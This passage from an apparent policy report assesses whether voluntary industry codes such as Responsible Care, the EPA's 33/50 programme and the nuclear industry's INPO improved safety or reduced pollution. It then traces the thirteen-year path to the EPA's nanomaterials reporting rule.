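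Because the response rate was low, the true share of invited organisations with a programme or training for nanomaterials could be anywhere from 16 per cent, if none of the 275 that did not take part had one, to 93 per cent, if all of them did. Nobody visited the sites to check the answers, and managers of sites with poor safety practices had an obvious reason not to reply.

Later surveys have been smaller. *An Exploratory Assessment of Applying Risk Management Practices to Engineered Nanomaterials* covers 34 companies, most of them European, and 28 said their awareness of the risks informed their health and safety practices. NIOSH surveyed North American companies online in late 2019, partly to find out whether its guidance was having any effect, and 45 organisations completed the survey (Neu-Baker, Eastlake and Hodson, 2022, *Results of the 2019 Survey of Engineered Nanomaterial Occupational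 Health and Safety*). These samples are too small, and too different from the one in 2006, to show whether workplaces had become safer.

### Why comparing members with non-members can mislead

Comparing firms that joined a voluntary programme with firms that did not can give a misleading estimate of its effect. Firms choose whether to join, and whatever leads them to join may also affect how safe or clean they are. Economists call this the self-selection problem.

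Suppose a voluntary code has no effect. An industry has 100 plants of equal size, of which 50 already plan to install equipment that will cut their emissions by 30 per cent, while the other 50 plan no change. Joining is easy for a plant that is about to improve anyway, so 40 of the improving plants join and only 10 of the others do. Members then cut their emissions by an average of 24 per cent and non-members by 6 per cent. Anyone comparing the two groups could mistake this gap of 18 percentage points for an effect of the code.

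Self-selection can also hide a real benefit. Suppose that hazardous plants normally have four accidents a year per 100 plants, ordinary plants have one, and a voluntary code halves both rates for its members. Hazardous plants have more need of the reputation that membership brings, so they make up 80 of the code's 100 members and 20 of 100 non-members. Members will then have 1.7 accidents a year and non-members 1.6, so members look slightly less safe even though the code has halved their accidents.

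Nobody can tell in advance whether the bias in a real industry will overstate or understate a programme's effect. A study has to estimate what members would have done if they had not joined, and its result depends heavily on how it makes that estimate.

### Responsible Care and pollution

The American chemical industry adopted its own version of Responsible Care at the end of the 1980s. After the Bhopal disaster and other accidents, the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the industry had fallen from 30 per cent in 1980 to 14 per cent in 1990. The main trade association, now called the American Chemistry Council, made the code a condition of membership. The code contained more than 100 management practices but no targets for emissions. A company had to keep reducing its waste, for example, but could decide by how much, and could in principle comply by using less office paper.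 Members assessed themselves, and the association had not expelled any of them for failing to follow the code.

King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), tested the code against the Toxic Release Inventory, the public record of emissions that American plants must report. The data covered 3,606 plants and about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996. They weighted each chemical by toxicity, so that a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. They then predicted each plant's emissions from its size and branch of the industry, and measured how far actual emissions were above or below the prediction.

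Firms that emitted more than their size and products would predict were more likely to be members when the code began. Adverse selection would produce this pattern, although King and Lenox found no sign that good performers had begun to leave by 1996.

Members then improved more slowly than non-members, by about 0.045 standard deviations a year. This difference is small but unlikely to be due to chance. When King and Lenox compared each firm only with itself over time, which removes any fixed difference between firms, they could no longer distinguish the effect from zero. That test has little power because it relies on firms that joined or left during the period, and there were few of them. King and Lenox described the evidence for slower improvement as weak, but they were more confident that the code had not made members improve faster.

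The whole industry's toxicity-weighted emissions fell by nearly half during these years. After 1990 the annual rate of improvement rose by about 11 percentage points among non-members and by less than 2 among members. One explanation King and Lenox offer is that the code turned public attention towards the firms outside it. If so, the code helped non-members improve, but a comparison of members with non-members would make it look less effective as a result.

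Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, in *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?* (2013), dealt with self-selection more directly. They used instruments, which are factors that make a firm more likely to join but have no direct effect on the plant being studied, and drew them from the firm's other plants. If local regulators force Dow Chemical to clean up a plant in New Jersey, the company has already done some of the work that membership requires, so it is more likely to join. The pressure in New Jersey should not by itself change emissions at a Dow plant in Louisiana. Using only the variation in membership that the instruments predict can reduce the bias from firms' own reasons for joining.

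In the published version, which covers 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001, membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9 per cent compared with an equivalent plant outside the code. Pollution across all plants was falling by 4 per cent a year, so the increase offset roughly four years of that decline. Membership may have had this effect by reassuring regulators, neighbours and campaigners, which reduced the pressure to improve.

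The exact figure is uncertain. An earlier draft with fewer plants put the effect on pollution per employee between a 2 per cent cut and a 12 per cent rise. The method also assumes that a company does not copy cleaner technology from one plant to another. If Dow learned something in New Jersey and used it in Louisiana, the instrument would affect emissions directly. Still, neither version found an average reduction. Some theories predict that a minority of plants will make an effort while others free ride. The draft looked for such plants and found a statistically clear reduction at only about 1 per cent of members' plants.

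### Responsible Care and accidents

After the Deepwater Horizon oil spill in 2010, a national commission recommended that the American drilling industry regulate itself on the model of Responsible Care. At the time nobody had tested whether the code reduced accidents. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran tested this in *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?*, using data on 2,963 chemical plants from 1988 to 2001. They counted work-related accidents that killed at least one person or put at least three in hospital, which employers must report by law. They found 304 such accidents in 23,780 plant-years (a plant-year is one plant operating for one year).

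Members had 1.59 accidents per 100 plants a year, compared with 1.12 for non-members. But their plants differed in size, pollution and other ways that might make them more dangerous. After correcting for measured differences and for self-selection, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran estimated that members would have had 4.31 accidents per 100 plants a year without the code and 1.32 with it, a reduction of 69 per cent.

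The instrument this time was the share of a firm's toxic emissions that consisted of hazardous air pollutants. Federal law already required firms to control these pollutants, so a firm with a high share could meet the code's pollution requirements at little extra cost. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran argue that the share should not affect accidents directly, because an incinerator on a chimney does not stop a worker from falling or a reactor from overheating. This is reasonable, but the share also reflects which chemicals a firm handles, and some chemicals are more likely than others to catch fire or explode.

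The size of the benefit is very uncertain. The result is statistically significant only at the 10 per cent level, a looser standard than the usual 5 per cent. The estimated reduction in fatal accidents, of which there were about 110, could easily be due to chance. A simpler method, which matches members with non-members that have similar recorded characteristics, gives a reduction of only 0.66 accidents per 100 plants a year.

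Two of Finger and Gamper-Rabindran's estimates cannot both be right. They estimated that without the code, members would have had 4.31 accidents of all kinds per 100 plants a year. But they also estimated 6.70 for a narrower group within that total, based on 212 accidents that involved either a failure in a chemical process or a breach of safety rules related to the code. The data may well show that the code helped, but they cannot support a figure as exact as 69 per cent.

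### How one code could fail on pollution and help with accidents

A firm saves money by preventing a serious accident. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran use a figure of $26 million in property damage per accident, before any compensation or rise in insurance premiums. By contrast, many of the emissions in the pollution studies were legal and cost the firm little or nothing, so reducing them may only add to its costs.

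Pollution and accidents are also prevented in different ways. To cut pollution, a firm often has to redesign its process or buy equipment to treat the waste. Accidents can fall when senior managers pay more attention to safety, and Responsible Care was well suited to making them do so. Chief executives signed an annual report on their firm's performance, met their counterparts from other companies and came under pressure if they lagged. Plants had to audit their own safety. Workers also had a strong reason to cooperate, since accidents would hurt them.

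If this explanation is right, a code without sanctions works best where firms already gain from safety and mainly need reminding. It would give less protection to a plant's neighbours, whose losses the firm may never have to pay for. Most harm from nanomaterials would probably resemble the pollution case, because a slow disease among workers does not stop production or damage the factory.

The accident benefit may also have been temporary. Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2014), in *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation*, applied a similar model to data from 1995 to 2010 and found that members no longer had a significant advantage. They suggest that only the early members gained, or that the rest of the industry had caught up.

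Binding rules could explain some of the catching up by firms outside the code. The federal workplace safety agency issued a rule on hazardous chemical processes in 1992. *Third Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado, 2013) cites an estimate that laws and regulations covered 13 per cent of the code's activities in 1988 and 75 per cent in 2002. If so, the code led its members to adopt many practices a few years before the law made other firms adopt them.

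### What outside certification changed

For its first fifteen years or so, Responsible Care had no independent check on its members. In 1992 a campaign organisation, the Public Interest Research Group, telephoned 192 member facilities with nine questions about policies that the code required them to make public. Only 58 per cent responded, and 17 per cent of those answered every question. The industry association that ran the programme introduced a form of peer review in 1996, but when the campaigners repeated the survey in 1998, only a quarter of the facilities were willing and able to provide the information.

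King and Lenox had suggested that a code like this might need sanctions imposed by well-informed outsiders. From 2005 the association required every member to hire an accredited auditor, complete the first audit by the end of 2007 and renew its certificate every three years. King later wrote, in the Tuck School of Business's *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, that a government report had credited the research with directly helping to improve the code.

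The change let economists measure how much members improved after 2005 and subtract the improvement at non-members' plants over the same period, which should remove the effect of new technology or laws that applied to everyone. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) did this for emissions at 821 plants between 1996 and 2010 and found no discernible effect. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) found no significant effect on the probability or severity of accidents at 1,136 plants.

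These results challenge the view that independent audits fix weak codes. The most likely explanation is that auditors checked whether a company had a system for setting environmental and safety goals and reviewing its progress, while the code did not specify how low emissions should be. A heavily polluting plant with well-kept records could therefore pass. Responsible Care has not audited plants against a fixed limit on emissions or exposure, which would be a different test.

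The association has since asked for more information about results. According to the American Chemistry Council's *Measuring Our Progress to Enhance Our Performance*, audits remain compulsory, and members began to report additional measures in 2024, including more data on air emissions. The studies of certification end in 2010, so they cannot show whether the additional reporting has helped.

### The 33/50 programme

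Unlike Responsible Care, the EPA's 33/50 programme had numerical targets. Launched in 1991, it invited companies to reduce their releases and transfers of 17 high-priority toxic chemicals. According to Resources' *A Voluntary Approach to Environmental Regulation*, the goals were a 33 per cent cut by 1992 and a 50 per cent cut by 1995, both measured from 1988.

Starting the count in 1988 made the programme look more effective than it was. If releases fell from 100 tonnes in 1988 to 80 in 1991 and 50 in 1995, the programme would have reached its goal exactly, but 20 tonnes of the 50-tonne reduction would have come before any company could join.

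Companies also had other reasons to cut their toxic releases. Some had approached the EPA and promised to improve after an advertisement named them as major polluters. In *Impact of EPA's Voluntary 33/50 Program on Toxic Releases*, Bi and Khanna cite such publicity and a coming law on toxic air pollutants as further reasons why the programme may have received too much credit. A firm that expected to need new equipment under the law could buy it early, join the programme and receive recognition for a voluntary cut.

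Economists studying the US Environmental Protection Agency's 33/50 Program had to separate its effect from cuts that would have happened anyway. In *EPA's Voluntary 33/50 Program*, Khanna and Damon (1999) found that participants in the chemical industry reduced their toxic releases by more than non-participants did, even after allowing for self-selection. But in 2006 Gamper-Rabindran found that participants in several key industries had not reduced their emissions of the target chemicals when emissions were weighted by their effect on health. Martina Vidovic and Neha Khanna also concluded, in studies from 2007 and 2012, that the programme had been ineffective.

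*Reassessment of the Impact of the EPA's Voluntary 33/50 Program* (Bi and Khanna, 2012) re-examined the years from 1988 to 1995, and Li and colleagues list it among the studies that found the programme effective. (The Khanna of this study and the one from 1999 is Madhu Khanna, not the economist Neha Khanna.) The studies may disagree partly because they measure different things. A firm can reduce its total tonnage while still using its most dangerous chemicals, so a programme can lower the tonnage without reducing the harm to health.

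The 33/50 programme probably caused less of the fall in emissions than a simple count from 1988 would suggest, and its true effect is still in doubt. Comparing participants with non-participants could also hide some of that effect. If the programme worked mainly because firms feared a stricter law, the same fear would have led some non-participants to cut emissions too, and the two groups would look alike even though the threat was effective.

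All of these studies compare firms subject to the same laws, so they estimate what a voluntary programme added to regulation and cannot show how it would perform alone. They also relied on mandatory reporting to the Toxic Release Inventory, without which nobody could have checked the members' emissions. Neither the American nor the French reporting rule for nanomaterials produces a public record of each plant's annual releases, so a similar study of a nanotechnology code would be very hard to carry out.

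### Disasters too rare to count

King and Lenox studied emissions partly because accidents are too rare to reveal much about a firm's performance. Even with 14 years of data on nearly 3,000 plants, the accident study detected no clear effect on deaths. An effect on accidents on the scale of Bhopal would be even harder to detect, because they are far rarer than deaths at work.

Suppose that each plant has a 1 in 100,000 chance of a disaster each year and that joining a voluntary code halves it. A study would need about 75 disasters, 50 among non-members and 25 among members, to have a good chance of detecting the difference. That would take five million plant-years in each group, or more than 3,000 years for an industry of 3,000 plants, half of them members.

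Researchers can only study smaller accidents and use them to infer the risk of larger ones. This is reasonable where both have the same causes. A leaking valve may injure three workers, but a similar leak of a different chemical could kill thousands if the wind were blowing towards a town. If Responsible Care led plants to maintain their valves better, it probably reduced the risk of both kinds of accident. The 212 accidents in the narrower group, many of them leaks, fires and explosions, are therefore better evidence about large accidents than falls from ladders are.

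A voluntary code could halve the number of injuries at work without changing the risk of disasters that do not begin as ordinary accidents. Better maintenance would not stop an employee who meant to release a pathogen, and a plant's record of small leaks cannot be used to predict a chemical reaction that no one knew was possible.

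## How nuclear operators regulated themselves after Three Mile Island

Supporters of self-regulation often cite the American nuclear industry as proof that firms can guard against disaster, though meltdowns are too rare to judge a safety scheme by counting them. In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island partly melted down. The accident did very little harm to health, but a presidential commission called for strict federal standards and told the industry to set and police its own standards as well. That December the utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), a non-profit organisation. Every company licensed to operate or build a commercial nuclear plant in the United States has belonged to INPO continuously, according to the *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety* (2026), which the federal regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC),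 prepared with INPO.

The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) looks weak on paper. *Nuclear Regulation* (1991), a report by Congress's audit office, the GAO, found that INPO had no legal authority over the utilities. The utilities it inspects also control it, since they fund it and their chief executives fill most of its board.

### Inspections and the closed room

In *Changing Business as Usual* (2011), the national commission on the Deepwater Horizon oil spill described INPO's methods in detail because it was considering them as a model for offshore drilling. At the time, 26 utilities ran 104 reactors at 66 sites, and INPO inspected each site every two years. A team had about 20 members. A third were permanent staff, a third were on loan from utilities for 18 to 24 months, and the rest came from other utilities for that inspection only. They studied the plant's data for two weeks,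 spent two weeks on site, and took another week or two to write and review the report. They watched operators work through exercises in a simulator and examined how the plant dealt with its own mistakes. They avoided checklists, which might have encouraged managers to tick boxes.

INPO then graded the site from 1 (best) to 5. About 40 per cent of sites received a 1, and 10 to 15 per cent a 3 or 4. Once a year INPO's president gathered the 26 chief executives in a private room and told them every site's grade. An executive whose plant received a 4 had to explain the grade immediately, and the others might offer to lend staff. At the dinner for all conference guests, INPO named only the plants with a 1.

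Chief executives in Responsible Care also met, but for years they relied on their own companies' assessments. Nuclear executives, by contrast, have to account for the findings of outside reactor operators in front of people who know enough to judge their explanations.

INPO also meets the NRC four times a year and notifies it of serious problems at particular plants. A utility that ignores its peers may therefore have to deal with an agency that can close the plant. Staff training comes close to enforced self-regulation, because INPO's work there has legal force of its own. An NRC rule covers the training, and a board that INPO runs accredits the programmes under yearly NRC oversight, as INPO's Jeff Place explained to Gallier (2026) in *Jeff Place on INPO’s strategy for industry growth*.

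### The insurer

American utilities insure their reactors against on-site damage through Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), an industry-owned mutual company. NEIL's staff visit the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) at least once a year to look at the grades it gives plants, and plants with top grades pay lower premiums. A utility that left INPO would have to show NEIL that it had arranged equivalent oversight, and as of 2011 none had tried.

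A utility could hardly do without NEIL, because after Three Mile Island the NRC began to require on-site property insurance, now at least $1.06 billion per site, and NEIL is the only company that supplies it. INPO membership is legally voluntary, but the insurance requirement makes it very expensive to leave.

Compulsory insurance can make firms careless if the insurer cannot see what they do. This arrangement avoids that problem because NEIL has an experienced inspection team's judgement of every plant. Its policies cover the utility's own losses and not the neighbours' injuries, but a meltdown would cause both, so a premium that rewards protecting the reactor also helps the neighbours. This would not apply to a hazard that harmed outsiders but left the factory intact.

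### Peach Bottom

Philadelphia Electric, which ran the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, resisted INPO for three years. Much of the evidence for this comes from a confidential letter that INPO's president, Zack Pate, wrote to the company's board in January 1988. The letter became public after the company's president, Austin, forwarded it to the NRC (Austin, 1988).

In December 1984, INPO warned the company's two top executives that Peach Bottom's performance was declining. A year later it gave the plant a 5, on a scale where lower numbers are better. Pate wrote to the chief executive, sent a team to check on progress, and met him privately after operators mishandled the control rods, which regulate the reactor's power. Inspectors saw some improvement in October 1986 and changed the grade to 4.

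Late that year the company hired six engineers from General Electric to make the control room more professional. The operators resented them. The engineers complained to managers about the operators' behaviour, and when nothing changed, they went to the NRC. The NRC's *Information Notice No. 87-21* (1987) records that on 24 March 1987 the agency received information that operators had been asleep on duty. A week later the NRC ordered the plant to shut down.

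*Changing Business as Usual* says INPO's concerns prompted the shutdown, but these dates suggest that the engineers did. The NRC found that the sleeping had gone on for at least five months, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nuclear Plant Ordered Closed* (1987), so it had begun by the time INPO told the company about its better grade. Visits that a plant can prepare for are a poor way to catch people sleeping on the night shift. The spill commission also wrote that a grade of 5 triggers a shutdown, yet Peach Bottom stayed open for more than a year after first receiving a 5.

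INPO had more influence once the plant was closed. It formed a panel of five industry advisers at the chief executive's request. But the company sent the NRC a recovery plan in August 1987 without properly consulting the panel. INPO and the panel thought the main fault lay at headquarters, where nothing fundamental had changed. In September INPO rated the plant 5 again. At a meeting in October the chief executive asked, in effect, why INPO was still bringing him problems when the company had just reorganised.

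Pate then wrote to the board, calling the operators' conduct "an embarrassment to the industry and to the nation" and pointing out that the company had punished operators and plant managers but nobody at headquarters. He also asked the company to show the letter to NEIL, the plant's co-owners and the head of the NRC. Austin forwarded it on 29 January and resigned on 3 February, according to the campaign group Three Mile Island Alert. In March the company announced that its chief executive would retire in April (NRC's *Preliminary Notification of Event or Unusual Occurrence* (1988)).

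INPO had correctly identified a badly run plant more than two years before the shutdown, but it could not make the company fix it. It helped to remove the executives only when the company needed the NRC's permission to restart. By then the idle reactors were also costing a great deal. The *Los Angeles Times* article *NRC Grants a 2nd Chance to Plant Shut for Napping* (1989) put the cost of the closure at about $250 million, including the company's share of a $1.25 million fine. The fine was the largest the NRC had ever imposed, but it made up less than 1% of the total cost.

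NEIL's role was less impressive. From November 1984 it was entitled to a copy of every INPO evaluation of the company's reactors, but Pate's chronology contains no mention of pressure from the insurer before the shutdown.

### Secrecy and candour

INPO does not publish its grades or reports, so people who live near a plant cannot find out what other operators think of it. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an American advocacy group, has accused INPO of not inspecting some plants rigorously enough, and has asked whether an inspector paid by the industry can be impartial.

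INPO says in the NRC report that its inspectors depend on frank conversations with plant staff, who need to know that INPO will use what they say privately and constructively. This is a convincing reason to keep interviews and near-miss reports confidential, because a utility might otherwise hide near misses to keep them from journalists and lawyers. It is a weaker reason to withhold a single grade for each plant, although utilities would probably fight harder over a public grade and inspectors might soften it.

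Confidentiality did not make the managers at Peach Bottom candid. In December 1987 the company at first refused to show INPO its own interviews about the sleeping operators. Publicity also seems to have worked quickly, since executives who had withstood private criticism for three years left within months of the letter's release. But Pate might not have written the letter so bluntly if he had expected the public to read it.

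Secrecy makes INPO's own progress hard to judge too. INPO wants to halve the number of "consequential events", its term for possible precursors of more serious ones. In January 2025 it wrote that doing so was "proving to be challenging". A year later Place told Gallier that the industry had beaten the annual target every year. Both statements may be true, but outsiders do not have the figures to check.

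### What the safety record shows

The spill commission reported that the industry had greatly reduced automatic emergency shutdowns over thirty years and cut what it called collective radiation accident rates to a sixth of their 1980s level. By the end of 2024, the median plant could supply more than 93 per cent of its maximum output. Emergency shutdowns rose in late 2023 and early 2024 after two years of record lows, and INPO and the utilities took steps to reverse the trend.

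These gains were not all due to INPO. After Three Mile Island the government also introduced many safety reforms, including a separate enforcement office at the NRC (Nilsen, *Trump has undermined the agency*, 2026). Utilities had a commercial motive as well. Place told Camacho that recovering from a simple emergency shutdown costs about $10 million (*A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman*, 2026). Camacho also cites a 1998 modelling study from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, which found that INPO's work led to fewer unexpected shutdowns and more time at full output. But every operator joined INPO, so researchers cannot compare members with non-members, as they could for Responsible Care.

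The absence of another meltdown is limited evidence of safety. Roughly 100 reactors over 45 years make 4,500 reactor-years. If each reactor had a 1 in 1,000 chance of a meltdown per year, the probability of none in that time would be about 1 per cent, so the annual risk was almost certainly lower than 1 in 1,000. The probability of none would be 64 per cent at an annual risk of 1 in 10,000, and 96 per cent at 1 in 100,000. The record therefore hardly distinguishes between these two levels of risk, and it cannot show whether INPO lowered the risk from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000.

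### Why it worked for utilities

Rees, in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), treats INPO as a surprising success for self-regulation. His account and the later record suggest that five conditions contributed to this success. The industry had few firms, so no utility could stop cooperating unnoticed. An accident at one plant threatened every utility. Most utilities were local monopolies that did not compete on price, so one could teach another how to prevent breakdowns without losing customers. Their plants were similar enough for an engineer from one to judge another. Finally, a strong regulator backed INPO.

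The utilities' shared fate was probably the main reason they started INPO. Industry officials told Rees that before Three Mile Island each utility had behaved like an "island unto itself". In *Self-Regulation in the US Commercial Nuclear Power Industry*, Ellis (2015) counts 237 plants that utilities ordered between 1965 and 1978, and 97 that they cancelled. Many plants now sell into competitive electricity markets and their owners have stayed in INPO, which suggests that the lack of price competition may matter less once cooperation has become a habit.

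The table compares the utilities with two industries that might copy or join them.

| Condition | Nuclear utilities | Offshore drilling, 2011 | New reactor developers, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few firms | 26 operators in 2011 | Many, from oil majors to small independents | Dozens |
| Shared fate | Yes | Yes | Yes, with the existing plants too |
| Little price competition | Yes, when INPO began | No | No |
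| Comparable plants | A few designs at fixed sites | Rigs move, and wells and equipment vary | Many untried designs |
| Strong regulator | Yes | No | Uncertain |

### Offshore drilling

The Deepwater Horizon disaster gave oil companies a shared fate, much as Three Mile Island had for utilities. The drilling moratorium that followed hurt firms that had nothing to do with BP's well. The government also had more power over drillers than over utilities, because it managed the oil on the public's behalf and could make joining a safety body a condition of every lease.

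Sharing information was a bigger obstacle. Drilling technology changed quickly and differed between firms, and the head of the federal offshore agency warned that companies might not want rivals' inspectors to see their technology. Executives also wanted assurance that joint safety work would not expose them to antitrust claims.

Federal rules for drilling were weak, partly because the agency had adopted many of them from the American Petroleum Institute, also the industry's main lobbyist. An industry representative told the commission that the institute's standards had come to reflect the "lowest common denominator". Federal rules set no meaningful requirements for cementing a well, and a failed cement job contributed to the disaster. Between 2004 and 2009, the death rate per hour worked was more than four times higher in American waters than in European ones, although many of the same companies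 operated in both.

Insurers also had less influence over offshore oil companies than over nuclear operators. The law capped a company's liability for most spill damages at $75 million unless it had been grossly negligent or broken a regulation, while BP's spill cost tens of billions. When Congress considered raising the cap, small operators objected that they could not afford the premiums.

*Changing Business as Usual* still recommended a safety institute for the oil industry, separate from the American Petroleum Institute. Companies might have to report their audit scores to their directors and insurers. But the commission wanted the institute only as a supplement to stronger government oversight.

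### Newcomers and a smaller regulator

Conditions in the nuclear industry are now changing. Camacho reported that by April 2026 only one of nine companies in a federal pilot programme for new reactors had joined INPO's programme for suppliers. Eleven reactor vendors belonged to the supplier programme in all, and INPO had confidentiality agreements with seven more. Aalo Atomics, a developer in the pilot, said it was too early to commit to INPO's framework because the NRC had not settled how it would oversee very small reactors. Many would-be developers still have designs only on paper, and some may join when they need insurance.

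The NRC is also reducing its inspections. In March 2026 it voted for changes that, together with others made in 2025 and some still proposed, would cut routine inspection hours by 38 per cent (NRC's *Backgrounder on Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Oversight Process*). Its chair, Ho Nieh, has defended the cuts by citing the industry's strong safety culture, and told Camacho that INPO's assessments are "way more intrusive than anything the NRC does". He may be right, but INPO's success would then have weakened the regulator that gave INPO much of its influence. Allison Macfarlane, a former NRC chair, told Nilsen that self-inspections had overlooked safety problems at Japan's Fukushima plant before its meltdown in 2011.

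The NRC will keep two resident inspectors at each American plant, and it can still order a shutdown. It ordered Peach Bottom to shut down only after General Electric engineers had reported a problem that Philadelphia Electric's managers had failed to fix.

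## Whether binding rules arrive in time and can be revised

The NRC could close Peach Bottom a week after it heard about the sleeping operators because it already had the legal power to do so. With a new technology, a government often has to write the rule first, and supporters of voluntary codes say that this takes too long and that the finished rule is hard to change. The American reporting rule for nanomaterials took thirteen years, from the EPA's first public meeting on the subject in June 2005 to the August 2018 deadline for firms' reports on existing materials. This seems to support the complaint about delay, although formal rule-making took up only part of that time and the voluntary programme was slow too.

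### Thirteen years to a reporting rule

| Period | What happened | Months |
|---|---|---|
| June 2005 to January 2008 | EPA designed the voluntary programme | 31 |
| January 2008 to January 2009 | Programme ran until the interim report | 12 |
| January 2009 to November 2010 | EPA drafted binding rules | 22 |
| November 2010 to October 2014 | White House held the drafts | 47 |
| October 2014 to April 2015 | White House reviewed a reduced version, which EPA then proposed | 6 |
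| April 2015 to January 2017 | Public comment, revision and final rule | 21 |
| January to August 2017 | Wait for the rule to take effect | 7 |
| August 2017 to August 2018 | Time for firms to report on existing materials | 12 |

The EPA's *Nanoscale Materials; Notice of Public Meeting* (2005) describes voluntary programmes as more flexible and generally less resource-intensive. Bergeson reports that the agency's advisory committee delivered a framework on 22 November 2005, only five months after the meeting. But the EPA did not open its public design process until October 2006. It then held two expert consultations and a public meeting, and asked for comments on a concept paper.

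The EPA also needed White House approval for its questions. American law requires this when a federal agency puts the same questions to ten or more people, even if answering is voluntary. It therefore went through much of the procedure that a voluntary programme was supposed to avoid. That procedure does not explain the eleven months between the committee's advice and the start of the design process.

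After the disappointing interim report, the EPA planned three binding rules. Two would require firms to report what they knew about their nanomaterials and to notify the agency before putting one to a new use. The third would require health tests on 15 to 20 materials. In May 2010 GAO reported that the EPA meant to propose all three that December, but foresaw trouble with the testing rule. To require tests, the agency had to show either that a chemical might pose an unreasonable risk or that firms made it in large quantities and people or the environment were substantially exposed. Both were hard to show because many nanomaterials had little safety data and low production volumes.

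The longest delay came at the White House budget office, which reviews important rules before an agency proposes them. It had 90 days for each review but held the reporting and new-use drafts for nearly four years. Denison (2014, *A hint of movement in the Super Slo-Mo that is nanoregulation*) mentions some resistance from industry but puts more of the blame on officials whose job was to promote nanotechnology. They apparently feared that even a duty to report would stigmatise the materials. Denison reports this as talk in Washington, so the evidence is thin. The same office also held two other chemical proposals for 1,213 and 619 days (Denison 2013, *Stymied at every turn*), which suggests that the problem went beyond nanotechnology.

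In October 2014 the EPA withdrew the drafts and resubmitted the reporting rule but not the new-use rule (JD Supra's *EPA Reworks Strategy for Regulation*). It had never sent the testing rule for review. The delay had weakened the new-use rule, which could cover only uses that had not yet begun. In 2010, people GAO consulted had warned that many uses had already begun.

The EPA took 21 months to get from proposal to final rule, the part of the process that critics of regulation usually have in mind. It had spent ten months longer than that designing the voluntary programme. The agency extended the comment period and received nearly 70 comments, and Congress amended the underlying statute before the EPA finished, according to Arnold & Porter's *EPA Issues Final Rule Requiring Reporting on Nanoscale Substances* (2017). The final version gave firms a year instead of six months to report on existing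 materials.

The EPA used some of that time to improve the rule. The proposal had exempted materials with "trace amounts" of nanoscale particles, and the EPA replaced this phrase with a threshold of 1 per cent by weight. It also dropped exemptions for zinc oxide and nanoclays after deciding that it had relied too heavily on the available data about them (Bergeson & Campbell's *EPA Promulgates Final TSCA Reporting and Recordkeeping Rule for Nanoscale Materials* (2017)).

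### Industry's requests for more time

The rule was due to take effect on 12 May 2017, but the EPA postponed it to 14 August because its guidance was not ready (EPA, *Chemical Substances When Manufactured or Processed as Nanoscale Materials*, 2017). Four days before the new date, six industry groups asked for a further delay, until six months after the final guidance came out. They complained that the draft guidance left basic questions open, such as whether the 1 per cent threshold included particles that a firm had produced by accident (DiLoreto, Hilbert, West and colleagues, *Request for Continued Stay of Nanoscale Materials Reporting Rule*, 2017). Firms had good reason to want an answer, because fines could reach $37,500 a day for each violation.

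One of the groups, the Nanotechnology Coalition, had already asked the EPA to withdraw the rule and propose it again. It gave the example of a company that sells the same carbon nanotube in lengths of 50, 60, 70, 80 and 90 nanometres and might feel obliged to test or report every one. The rule required less than that. It treated a different size as a separate form only if the firm had changed its process, the average size had changed by more than seven standard deviations, and another property, such as surface area, had also changed by more than seven standard deviations. If the standard deviation for size were 5 nanometres, the difference would have to exceed 35 nanometres, so only the 90-nanometre tube would differ enough from the 50-nanometre one. But the company would need measurements to know this, and a small firm might not have them.

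The EPA refused the second delay and published its final guidance on the day the rule took effect, according to Beveridge & Diamond's *EPA Releases Final Guidance on TSCA Section 8(a) Nanomaterial Reporting Rule*. Firms had no time to study the guidance before they had to start reporting new materials. The postponement accounts for only three months of the thirteen years.

Later reporting rules under the same statute have been delayed further. In April 2026 the EPA moved the start of reporting on PFAS, a group of long-lasting industrial chemicals, for the fourth time, Manufacturing Dive reported. It has also postponed the deadline for reporting health and safety studies on 16 other chemicals until May 2027 (EPA's *Reporting Deadline Extension for the Health and Safety Data Reporting Rule* (2026)).

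### How much time the voluntary programme saved

Without its four years at the White House, the reporting rule would have taken 56 months from the start of drafting to the day it took effect. The voluntary programme took 31 months to launch, about two years less, but it reached only about a tenth of the materials on the market.

The EPA lost more time by trying the voluntary and mandatory approaches one after the other. If it had started drafting a reporting rule in November 2005, as its advisers suggested, and had taken the same 56 months, the rule would have been in force by July 2010, seven years earlier than it was. That assumes the White House would have approved the rule, which is doubtful because the Bush administration thought existing law was adequate.

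The EPA imposed binding requirements much faster when it could use existing powers over a single firm. In 2008, the year the voluntary programme began, it used pre-market review to require exposure controls and testing for one manufacturer's carbon nanotubes. It needed a rule to extend the limits to other manufacturers, which it proposed in November 2009 and had not finished by March 2010 (GAO).

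*Settling into the midstream?* (Bosso, 2016) reviews nearly 90 scholarly papers on governing nanotechnology and argues that old statutes and agency routines shape how officials treat a new material. Bosso thought fundamental reform was unlikely without a perceived crisis. Congress amended the chemicals statute within weeks of the paper's publication, without a nanotechnology disaster to prompt it. But the statute was by then forty years old, and the EPA still uses molecular identity to decide whether a nanomaterial is new.

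### The European definition

Soft law can also be slow to change. In October 2011 the European Commission recommended a non-binding definition of nanomaterial. It covered materials in which at least half of the particles, by number, measured between 1 and 100 nanometres in one or more dimensions.

Counting particles gives very different results from weighing them. Suppose a powder contains equal numbers of spheres 50 and 500 nanometres wide, all of the same density. Half the particles are nanoscale, so the powder meets the European definition. But each large sphere weighs 1,000 times as much as a small one, so the small ones make up only 0.1 per cent of the weight, which is below the American threshold of 1 per cent.

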